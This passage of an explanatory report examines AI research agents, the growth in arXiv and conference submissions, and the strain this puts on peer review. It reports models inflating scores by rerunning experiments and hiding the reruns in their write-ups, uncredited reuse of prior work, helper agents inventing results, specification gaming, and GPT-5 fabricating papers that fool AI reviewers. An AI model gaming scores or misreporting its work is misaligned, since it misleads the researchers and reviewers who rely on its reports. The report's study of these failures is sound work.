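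The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. When an early experiment failed, they dropped the idea instead of designing a better test. The agent working on data shifts rejected all six of its approaches within the first fourteen hours, with more than four days left. It then wrote a paper arguing that a detector of this kind could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

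Both agents also consulted automated reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a person might have started again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers were over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Two questions make a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to decline, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. To check whether the scaffold explained the results,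 the team repeated the data-shift question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding some real data, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent had instructions to check the helpers' work and caught the problem each time.

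### Inflated results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

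On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only changes within the rules. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models nonetheless reported larger gains. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better results, which makes a useless method look good by luck. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged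 the earlier work behind them. As in the plagiarism study, only a reader who knew the literature would notice.

GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its results for Epoch but behaved well for Kirgis and colleagues, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The difference in tasks may explain this. Epoch asked for a higher score than an existing method, which the model could get by running the same thing many times. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a good paper, and no single number would have satisfied a reviewer. This is only a guess, since there were just one or two runs of each kind.

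Other evidence suggests that a difficult task can lead a system into bad practice. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites SciIntegrity-Bench, a benchmark that puts AI systems in research dilemmas where they could act improperly. Of 231 runs, 34.2% ended in failure or flawed output. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, since the designers built every case to cause trouble.

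Epoch also tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it or crediting earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so these models apparently had trouble implementing a good idea even when they did not have to come up with it.

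Models are changing quickly, and these results may already be somewhat out of date. In November, the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. But newer models have not closed the gap on less structured work. Also in November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on real tasks from Epoch's work.

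### Where a checker decides

These results contrast with what AI did in mathematics in the same months. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

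Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof, however well the accompanying paper reads. A system can therefore make thousands of bad attempts and lose little except computing time, because Lean will reject them all. The system's makers can discard the failures without misleading anyone, since a correct proof is just as correct if it was the only success in ten thousand attempts.

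King notes that proof establishes a mathematical claim, while an empirical science has to test its claims against the world. In an empirical science, failed attempts are part of the evidence because they affect how likely it is that the best result was luck. The hidden selection of results that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found in their audit is therefore very damaging in machine learning, though it would not matter for a proof that Lean had checked.

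Even a formal proof leaves some work for people. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but people must check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture and decide whether the theorem is worth proving. People had decided that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was worth proving long before the system started. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test, by contrast, had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question and when they had enough evidence, and they did worst at those decisions.

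The comparison is not entirely fair, because Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model that may be stronger than anything in the tests above. However, there is a similar pattern within machine learning, where some tasks have an automatic score. The company Prime Intellect ran 153 unaided attempts, with 18 models, at a contest to find better training methods for a small language model. It chose the contest for its quick feedback, and said it had no strong conviction that the methods would be useful for larger models. Kirgis and colleagues list the contest among several tests in which agents reportedly beat a human baseline.

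*ResearchGym* (2026) shows that a good check can make even an unreliable system useful. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted five research tasks three times each, and the original papers' own evaluation scripts graded the results. The agent improved on the starting methods in only one of the fifteen runs. But in that run it beat the human researchers' solution to a task from a paper that ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had highlighted. The good run was easy to find because every run had a score. If the runs had produced plausible essays instead, an expert would have had to read all fifteen.

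A score is still a weaker check than a proof. In Epoch's test, the models used random variation in the score to make their methods look better. Repeated measurement can prevent this. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, about a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, gives scores based on 200 runs of each solution. In that contest, Fable improved on a record-setting solution that two earlier models could not build on. As the title indicates, it was also good at specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal scoring rule without doing what the designers wanted. Anyone who relies on a score has to keep fixing the scoring rule as models find ways around it.

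The quality of a machine-generated result depends heavily on whether its field has a check that is easy to run, reliable and hard to fool. Formal mathematics has such a check, and contests to make a program faster or more accurate have something close to it if the organisers measure carefully. Much of what appears in papers has no such check, including explanations of why a method works and judgements about which question matters. In laboratory sciences, experiments provide a decisive check, but each one takes time and materials, so a system cannot discard thousands of wrong ideas as easily as it can in mathematics.

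### What people's choices do to headline results

Where no easy check exists, developers have often used peer review instead, and the result then depends heavily on who chose the papers and from how many. Suppose a venue accepts a fifth of the weak papers it receives, more or less at random. A developer who submits ten weak papers then has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance, which they can truthfully announce. Kirgis and colleagues object to blind review as a test of research systems for this reason, because papers are cheap to generate and a developer can report only the acceptances. Reviewers' decisions are quite random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

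Sakana AI did better than this by submitting to one venue and reporting its two failures along with its success. But people chose the three papers from a larger output, so the result reflects their selection as well as the system. The same probably applies to Carl. Autoscience's founder told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, so its four submissions were presumably not a random sample. At Agents4Science, hundreds of authors each chose what to submit.

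Choosing the best output is not dishonest in itself. Human researchers also abandon most of their ideas, and a tool that gives an expert one good draft in twenty could be worth having, though the expert who picks out that draft deserves part of the credit. The same results can also support very different headlines. One could accurately report that the *ResearchGym* agent beat human researchers or that it failed to improve on the starting method in fourteen of fifteen runs.

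Someone who downloads a released system gets its papers without editors to filter them. The best available estimate of unfiltered quality comes from Lu and colleagues, whose automated reviewer rated the average paper from The AI Scientist, running on recent models, as close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. But that reviewer processes only the manuscript, so it would miss many of the faults that Beel and colleagues found by looking at the code.

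## How much of the rise in submissions comes from machine-generated papers?

Nobody knows the share, and there appears to be no published estimate of how many papers come from released research systems such as The AI Scientist. Until late 2025, arXiv's unusual growth came from computer science, especially AI research. Since then, submissions have also jumped in mathematics and other fields where people can do research entirely at a desk, and AI tools are the most likely cause. But most of those papers probably come from researchers using general-purpose agents, not from downloaded systems that write papers on their own.

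### How fast submissions have grown

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Its staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, about one for every four or five papers. In October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, but total submissions still rose to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

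Conference submissions have risen too. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, from 75,000 authors. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people to cope. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference, for which 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews.

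### Four possible sources

Submissions may have risen because the field has grown, with more researchers doing more work. People may be writing more AI-assisted papers, in which a model does some of the coding or writing. Paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may be producing more of them. Or automated research systems may be producing machine-generated papers, in which the ideas, experiments and text come mainly from software. A single paper can belong to more than one of these groups, since a paper mill can also run an automated research system.

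The most useful study of arXiv's growth, *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026), is itself hard to classify. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, had Claude Opus 5.5 retrieve the data, run the statistics, draw the figures and write the first draft. He chose the questions, steered the model through about 60 exchanges and reviewed the analysis, so the paper only just counts as AI-assisted rather than machine-generated.

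### Two surges with different causes

Contaldi used only submission counts and the public information attached to each paper, and did not try to detect AI text. He modelled arXiv's growth as a steady exponential with a seasonal pattern, then searched for months when the growth rate changed, without specifying any dates in advance.

Apart from the pandemic years, the search found two changes. The first came in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Contaldi attributes it to the boom in AI research. Submissions with no computer science listing kept growing at about 8% a year, close to arXiv's historical rate, until November 2025, while those in the AI category grew at 47%. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026, just after several companies released models that could work for long periods without supervision. This time, most of the growth was in other fields.

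| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Above or below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24% | 33% | +6% |
| AI category alone | 41% | 43% | −5% |
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% | +27% |
| Statistics | 15% | 38% | +26% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% | +12% |
| Theoretical high-energy physics | 4% | 22% | +15% |
| Experimental high-energy physics | 14% | 11% | +15% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% | −12% |

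The growth columns compare January through September with the same months a year earlier. The last column compares December 2025 through September 2026 with each field's trend since 2022. All rows except the first two exclude papers also listed under computer science.

The two high-energy physics rows make a good test because theorists and experimenters share conferences, funders and publishing habits. Growth sped up among the theorists, who can do their work at a desk, and slowed slightly among the experimenters. The last column does not show this difference, but the experimenters' earlier trend was nearly flat and noisy, so their +15% is less reliable. Similarly, within mathematics, submissions in differential geometry nearly tripled between September 2025 and September 2026, while those in numerical analysis, which involves more computing, grew by a factor of 1.6.

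By Contaldi's growth rates, computer science submissions to arXiv grew by about two-thirds in two years, and those in the AI category roughly doubled. These estimates also cast doubt on larger increases reported elsewhere. Gault (2026) reported that computer science submissions had sextupled over the same period, and Avasthi (2026) gave a similar figure for the AI category alone.

About a third of the doubling in arXiv's monthly submissions between September 2024 and September 2026 continued the existing trend, and two-thirds exceeded it. Submissions to arXiv as a whole grew by 15.3% a year between January 2022 and November 2025. At that rate, the 20,569 submissions of September 2024 would have become about 27,300 by September 2026, and arXiv received about 13,000 more than that. However, September 2026 was an extreme month, and submissions averaged only 12% above trend over the ten months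 from December 2025.

AAAI and ICLR collected papers for their 2026 conferences during 2025, before the second surge. Their growth is therefore probably part of the earlier boom in AI research. But AI researchers were also well placed to use AI to write more papers, and the submission counts don't show how much each contributed.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, confirm the jump in mathematics with another method. They combined 18 other arXiv fields into a weighted average that had tracked mathematics closely from 2018 to 2025. From January to August 2026, mathematics submissions were 11.9% above that average. This is less than half of Contaldi's 27%, but the comparison fields were rising too, so the estimate excludes any boost that AI gave to mathematics and those fields alike. The data also end before September, when mathematics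 submissions were twice those of a year earlier.

Nee and colleagues say their method identifies an anomaly but not how much of it AI caused. Contaldi argues from the timing and the pattern across fields that AI is the cause. He acknowledges that some unrelated change in the formal sciences could look the same, though he knows of no candidate. Even if AI caused the whole excess, its size would not be a count of machine-generated papers. Some machine-generated papers may replace ones that people would have written anyway, and some of the extra papers may come from people who work faster with AI's help. The extra mathematics papers may also include good ones, given how well AI now does in that field.

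### A few prolific authors or many ordinary ones?

If a few people were running paper-writing software continuously, much of the increase should appear under a small number of names. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

Contaldi's data on mathematics do not suggest that authors who post many papers explain most of the growth. In September 2025, arXiv posted 3,945 mathematics papers under 8,267 different author names. A year later, it posted 8,203 papers under 13,536 names. He attributes two-thirds of the growth in papers to the larger number of authors. The number of people with more than five papers in the month rose from 3 to 53, but their papers are a small part of the total.

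However, comparing single months may exaggerate how many of these authors are new. A mathematician who goes from one paper a year to four is more likely to appear in any given month, so a comparison of two Septembers will tend to count some of that increase as extra authors. Nee and colleagues reduced this problem by using eight-month periods. They found 34% more papers from only 17% more authors, and the number of authors with at least ten papers rose from 107 to 289. Higher output per person therefore seems to matter more than Contaldi's split suggests, though the growth is still spread over thousands of people.

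More of these people are working alone. Contaldi found that single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. They rose by 44% in quantitative biology, even though the field's total output fell. These increases would fit researchers giving agents work that they used to share with colleagues or students. They would also fit people with little training submitting papers that a model wrote for them, and the counts do not show which is more common.

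Dietterich could still be right about moderators' time, because Contaldi's author data cover only papers that arXiv posted, and machine-generated papers may well be much more common among those it rejected. The blog Economist Writing Every Day quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, telling critics that "you don't see the stuff we reject", some of which he called egregious. ArXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) that rejection rates had climbed sharply since 2023 and that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not from established authors changing their habits. He had watched a chatbot produce a professional-looking paper on a "new theory of the universe" in under five minutes and then explain how to submit it to arXiv.

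Conference organisers see a similar problem. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the programme committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. They say many clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, but many others were excellent. Such reports from moderators and organisers are good evidence that the problem exists, but they rarely show how a paper was produced, and an incompetent paper by a human can look much like a bad machine-generated one.

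### What detectors and surveys can show

Text detectors estimate whether a model wrote a paper's prose, not whether it did the research. They may score a paper about a human experiment as fully AI-written if a model wrote it up, and they may miss a machine-generated paper that somebody has rephrased.

Even a detector's scores are easy to misread. In 2026 NeurIPS required people to write most of the text of its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. NeurIPS (2026) ran a detector called Pangram on 969 submissions, and 28.2% scored 100%. A paper can get that score even if people wrote some of it. Pangram cuts the paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports the share that it labels as AI-generated, and it can label a whole passage that way when AI wrote only part of it. With passages of about 100 words, only 2.2% of submissions scored 100%, but the detector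 also missed more AI-written text. None of ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test scored 100% with the shorter passages.

Comparisons over time are more informative. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, Pangram labelled at least half of the text as AI-generated in 5.6% of papers in 2025 and 43.7% in 2026. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT came out reached that level. AI writing has clearly spread fast in machine learning, but papers written entirely by AI were still rare a year ago. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a scan of ICLR 2026 submissions that found very few of them, and only 9% of papers with more than half AI content. AI text is also not confined to literature reviews, which need no experiments. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found a higher rate of AI text in reviews on arXiv,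 but more flagged papers among other kinds of research.

The share of papers containing AI text is a poor measure of how many extra papers are being written. Nee and colleagues cite an analysis of 7.3 million articles from four large publishers, which found that the share with AI-influenced text rose from about 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, arXiv submissions outside computer science grew at their usual rate. The two sets of papers differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that most of the AI text was in papers people would have written anyway.

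One study of individual scientists found that those who began using language models posted between 24% and 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. But as Contaldi explains, the study dated each author's adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Someone who submits five papers in a month has five chances to be flagged, so adoption will tend to coincide with busy months even if AI has no effect. Critics found that the method also produced an increase when they assigned adoption artificially.

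Surveys of AI use have not predicted the surge in submissions either. In one that Contaldi cites, economists and other social scientists used a popular coding agent the most in February 2026 and mathematicians used it the least, yet submissions grew fastest in mathematics. Mathematicians may have adopted the tools later or used different ones.

### Invented references

References to nonexistent works are among the few signs of careless AI use that outsiders can check. In a study published by The Lancet, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University looked for them in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 of these references in 2,810 papers.

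| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

This is a tenfold rise, though the latest figure is still under 0.4% of papers. About 9% of the references the software flagged may be genuine. The true number of invented references could still be much higher, because the study left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many invented ones the software missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions Nature's far larger estimate that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references.

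Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, which fits the spread of language models, but they also found signs of paper mills. For example, the same two people were the core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 invented references in total. About nine in ten of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, which could easily come from an author who asked a chatbot for a few citations and did not check them. Released research systems seem a less likely source, at least if they work like The AI Scientist, which searches a real index for papers to cite.

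### The share from released systems

If released systems had caused much of the growth, it should have started soon after their release and been strongest in machine learning, the field most of them work in. Sakana AI published the code for two versions of its system, in August 2024 and April 2025. Contaldi found no change in arXiv's growth rate between January 2023 and November 2025 other than the two he had already identified. When submissions jumped, the increase was largest in mathematics, while the AI category stayed slightly below its trend.

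The late-2025 models could have made older scaffolds more productive, but that effect should also have appeared first in machine learning. General-purpose agents explain the pattern better, because a mathematician can use one without downloading a research system. Contaldi used one this way for his paper.

This argument limits the contribution of released systems but does not show that it is zero. Contaldi's estimate for computer science has an uncertainty of about 2%, or roughly 400 papers a month at the September rate, so it could easily miss a few hundred machine-generated papers. The systems could also account for many of the papers that arXiv rejects. Measuring their share would require reliable records of how a large sample of papers was produced, including rejected ones. Authors have little reason to disclose this about a paper they want accepted.

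### What 100 cheap papers cost everyone else

Machine-generated papers can be a burden even if they are a small share of submissions. At Sakana AI's 2024 price of about $15 each, 100 papers would cost about $1,500. At ICLR 2026's average of 3.9 reviews per submission, they would need 390 reviews. Assuming each review takes three hours, that is 1,170 hours of mostly unpaid work. ICLR's reviewers wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each, so the 100 papers would take up the full workload of about 93 reviewers.

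The ratio of 3.9 reviews per submission may be too low for papers that receive a decision, because it includes submissions that were rejected early or withdrawn. Dividing all the reviews by the 13,763 papers that received a decision gives 5.5, which is too high because some withdrawn papers also had reviews. At 5.5 reviews each, the 100 papers would take about 1,650 hours to review.

No current price seems directly comparable to the $15, but the prices of newer systems give a range. The table uses a rate of $50 an hour for reviewers' time, which is also an assumption, so the 1,170 hours are worth $58,500.

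| Basis for the price | Cost of 100 papers | Value of reviewers' time, relative to that cost |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist in 2024, about $15 each | $1,500 | 39 times |
| Kosmos in late 2025, $200 a run | $20,000 | About 3 times |
| The six-day agents of Kirgis and colleagues in 2026, under $1,500 each in model fees | Under $150,000 | At least 0.4 times |

Kosmos produces research reports rather than conference submissions, and the six-day agents had a separate allowance for graphics processors, so these comparisons are rough. They show that the imbalance in money can shrink or even reverse when a system does more work on each paper. This doesn't help conferences much, because anyone who wants to submit in bulk will choose the cheap method, and the submitter's spending does not pay the reviewers.

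Time may be a better measure for someone who already has a subscription to a capable model. Contaldi's paper took about 3.75 hours from first question to complete draft, and he estimates that the same analysis would have taken at least a working week by conventional methods. He still had to check the result, but under the same assumptions as before, reviewing one such paper would take 11.7 hours, about three times as long as drafting it.

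## How can cheap papers weaken peer review itself?

Reviewers have limited time, so when submissions grow faster than the number of reviewers, each paper gets less attention. A hurried reviewer may judge a paper by surface signs, such as polished writing and impressive tables, or ask a language model for a verdict. When authors see papers succeed this way, they have a reason to write more of them, because making a paper look good takes less work than making it right. The extra papers leave reviewers with even less time for each one.

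Bergstrom and Gross (2026) point out in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that journals can't raise wages to attract more reviewers, as employers normally do in a labour shortage, because they mostly don't pay reviewers. They also note that authors reveal some of their private opinion of a paper by where they submit it. Careless reviewing would make this signal less reliable, since it gives a weak paper a better chance at a good journal. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), the economist Wolfgang Kuhle summarises their result as showing that peer review can collapse if reviews get noisier as submissions rise.

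### A model with two stable outcomes

Liu and colleagues use a small mathematical model to describe how authors and reviewers influence each other. Authors choose between writing for acceptance, by picking topics and presentation that reviewers are likely to reward, and doing exploratory research, which reviewers may fail to appreciate. Reviewers choose between careful review, which checks a paper's important claims, and superficial review, which relies on signs of merit that are quick to check. Both people and software can take any of these approaches.

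Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are superficial. An author gains α + βy more by writing for acceptance than by exploring. A reviewer gains γ + κx more by reviewing superficially than by reviewing carefully. Either difference can be negative, in which case the other choice leaves that person better off.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The author's advantage from writing for acceptance when every review is careful. It combines the savings in time and money with any difference in the chance of acceptance. |
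| β | How much that advantage grows if every review becomes superficial |
| γ | The reviewer's advantage from superficial review when no author writes for acceptance. It is the value of the time saved, minus the value the reviewer places on being accurate and any cost of being superficial. |
| κ | How much that advantage grows if every author writes for acceptance, because the workload rises |

An author is indifferent between the two kinds of research when α + βy = 0, which gives the threshold y* = −α/β. If β is positive, authors do better by writing for acceptance when the share of superficial reviews is above y*. A reviewer is indifferent between superficial and careful review when γ + κx = 0, which gives x* = −γ/κ. If κ is positive, reviewers do better by reviewing superficially when the share of authors writing for acceptance is above x*.

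Authors and reviewers gradually switch to whatever benefits them more. In the equations, x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(α + βy), and y changes at the rate y(1 − y)(γ + κx), multiplied by how fast reviewers adjust relative to authors. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) make change slow when nearly everyone already does the same thing.

Two outcomes are stable when α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive. In the first, every author explores and every reviewer is careful, and anyone who switches alone loses out because α and γ are negative. In the second, every author writes for acceptance and every review is superficial. Anyone who switches alone loses out here too, because an exploratory author would face reviewers who do not look closely enough to see the work's merit, and a careful reviewer would spend many more hours than colleagues do. People can therefore get stuck in the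 superficial outcome even if they would all prefer the careful one.

If both shares start below their thresholds, both fall to zero. If both start above, both rise until everyone has switched. If one starts above and the other below, they move in opposite directions at first, and the outcome depends on which crosses its threshold first.

### How cheaper production can tip the balance

Suppose β and κ are both 1, γ is −0.4, and authors and reviewers adjust at the same speed. At the start, 35% of authors write for acceptance and 40% of reviews are superficial. These numbers are illustrative, and the model is not a forecast for any real conference. The table compares two values of α, the second representing a fall in the cost of producing papers for acceptance.

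| | α = −0.6 | α = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for authors, y* | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Threshold for reviewers, x* | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Author's advantage at the start | −0.6 + 0.40 = −0.20 | −0.3 + 0.40 = +0.10 |
| Reviewer's advantage at the start | −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05 | −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05 |
| First movement | Both shares fall | x rises and y falls |
| Final outcome | Careful review | Superficial review |

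In the first case, both shares are below their thresholds, so careful review prevails. In the second case, careful review prevails if y falls from 0.40 to below 0.3 before x rises from 0.35 to above 0.4. But x has only half as far to go and starts out moving almost twice as fast. When x crosses 0.4, y has fallen only to about 0.39. From then on, reviewers too gain more from superficial review, and both shares rise.

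Cheaper production alone changed the outcome. Reviewers had the same workload and the same regard for accuracy in both cases, and at the start they were even becoming more careful. But the result depends on how quickly each group adjusts. If reviewers changed their habits five times as fast as authors, y would cross its threshold first and careful review would prevail from the same starting point.

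Making papers expensive again might not undo the damage. Once nearly all reviews are superficial, authors still have an advantage of about 0.4 from writing for acceptance, even if costs rise enough to return α to −0.6. Liu and colleagues suggest audits and rewards for careful reviewers to help a community recover.

The superficial outcome is also not necessarily bad. In Liu and colleagues' example, which uses different numbers, a venue accepts 65% of submissions in either outcome. If a paper written for acceptance is worth 60% as much to science as an exploratory one, the total value of accepted work is 40% lower in the superficial outcome, even though the number of publications is the same. If the paper written for acceptance is worth 20% more, the superficial outcome is better. The model therefore does not prove harm to science, because the result depends on the value assumed for papers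 written for acceptance.

The model also leaves out that real authors mix the two kinds of research and that most conferences can accept only a limited number of papers. When Liu and colleagues added such a limit, one of their simulations ended with careful reviews but a quarter of authors still writing for acceptance. When they let authors who write for acceptance produce twice as many papers as the others, the outcome with careful reviews was no longer stable. The second change is closer to what an automated research system does.

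If either β or κ is zero, authors and reviewers do not reinforce each other's bad habits. Liu and colleagues did not estimate either parameter from data. Existing evidence is relevant to whether both are positive, but it is stronger for some parts of the feedback loop than for others.

### Do busy reviewers cut corners?

The best evidence that κ is positive comes from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey conducted after the review process for the 2026 ICML conference. The survey received 1,486 responses, mostly from reviewers, half of whom had used a language model in reviewing. Those who admitted inappropriate or borderline use commonly blamed too many papers, too little time and uncertainty about the rules. One respondent cited "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". About three-quarters of the reviewers who used a language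 model said it saved them time.

This supports the feedback only weakly. People who have broken a rule have an obvious reason to blame their workload. The survey also did not test whether reviewers with more papers cut more corners, which is what κ measures.

More submissions do not always mean more work for each reviewer. ICML requires qualified authors to review, so the pool of reviewers grows when more people submit. In 2026, its reviewers wrote about five reviews each for the main programme. This rule protects reviewers less when the same authors each submit more papers, which automated production allows.

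Tired reviewers have long used the author's name as a shortcut. Kuhle models a reader who can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or spend time checking it. The author's reputation is the probability that the paper is correct. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the reader and a wrong one does 2 units of damage. If the time needed for checking is worth 0.2, the reader checks papers by authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. If the flood of papers makes attention scarcer and that time becomes worth 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75. Once it is worth two-thirds, the reader checks nothing, trusts famous researchers with reputations above two-thirds, and ignores everyone else, including unknown researchers.

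Kuhle cites an experiment in which an author's reputation had a large effect on reviewers. Among reviewers who saw only the junior co-author's name on a paper, 65% recommended rejecting it. The share fell to 48% among those who saw no name, and to 23% among those who saw only the name of the other author, a Nobel laureate. The large machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which makes it harder to judge a paper by reputation. The remaining shortcuts for their reviewers are the manuscript's appearance and a language model's opinion.

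Language models could also make careful review easier. In Kuhle's model, if the effort needed to check a paper falls proportionally faster than the effort needed to write one, readers check a wider range of papers, and start to check unknown and famous authors again. In one of his illustrations, the effort of writing halves while the attention needed for a check falls by three-quarters, and readers end up checking every paper.

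Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. If ordinary reviews are already this superficial, careful review is rarer than the model implies, and machine-generated papers have less of it to destroy.

### What automated reviewers let through

Fabricated papers are an extreme case of writing for acceptance. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such papers could fool automated reviewers. They kept the basic writing prompts of The AI Scientist but removed its experiments, so GPT-5 made up the results. GPT-5 used five tricks, separately and together. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper, and their average score decided whether it passed.

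Jiang and colleagues set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. The stricter one was meant to accept about 32% of real papers, matching the conference's acceptance rate. The looser one was the lowest score for which papers at or above it had at least a 50% chance of human acceptance.

| Trick in the fabricated papers | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, looser mark | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
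|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choosing favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Adding elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishing the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hiding a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The widely quoted 82% acceptance rate is for the most successful trick at the looser threshold. At the stricter threshold, which is a fairer comparison with a real conference, the same trick got 67% of papers accepted, still about twice the rate for real submissions. Even the least successful trick did about as well as real research.

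The AI reviewers often flagged a problem and still accepted the paper. o3 raised the most concerns, but it gave acceptance-level scores to 26–52% of the papers it had flagged, depending on the trick. Jiang and colleagues then instructed the reviewers to look for fabrication in a test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers flagged for integrity concerns rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The starting rate of 28% is lower than the main results would suggest, so the exact percentages may not be very stable. o3 correctly classified 67% of the papers as real or fabricated, while the other two models did no better than chance.

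The experiment shows that a venue relying on these reviewers alone would reward invented results. But it cannot estimate β, which measures how much more authors gain from writing for acceptance under superficial review than under careful review, because nobody reviewed the fabricated papers carefully. The reviewers were 2025 models that read each manuscript once and could not run code. Newer models may do better, although some fabrications leave no trace in the manuscript.

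Lu and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's automated reviewer on ordinary papers. They compared its verdicts with ICLR's decisions on papers from 2025 that could not have been in the underlying model's training data. Their human benchmark was the experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions.

| | Automated reviewer | Human committee |
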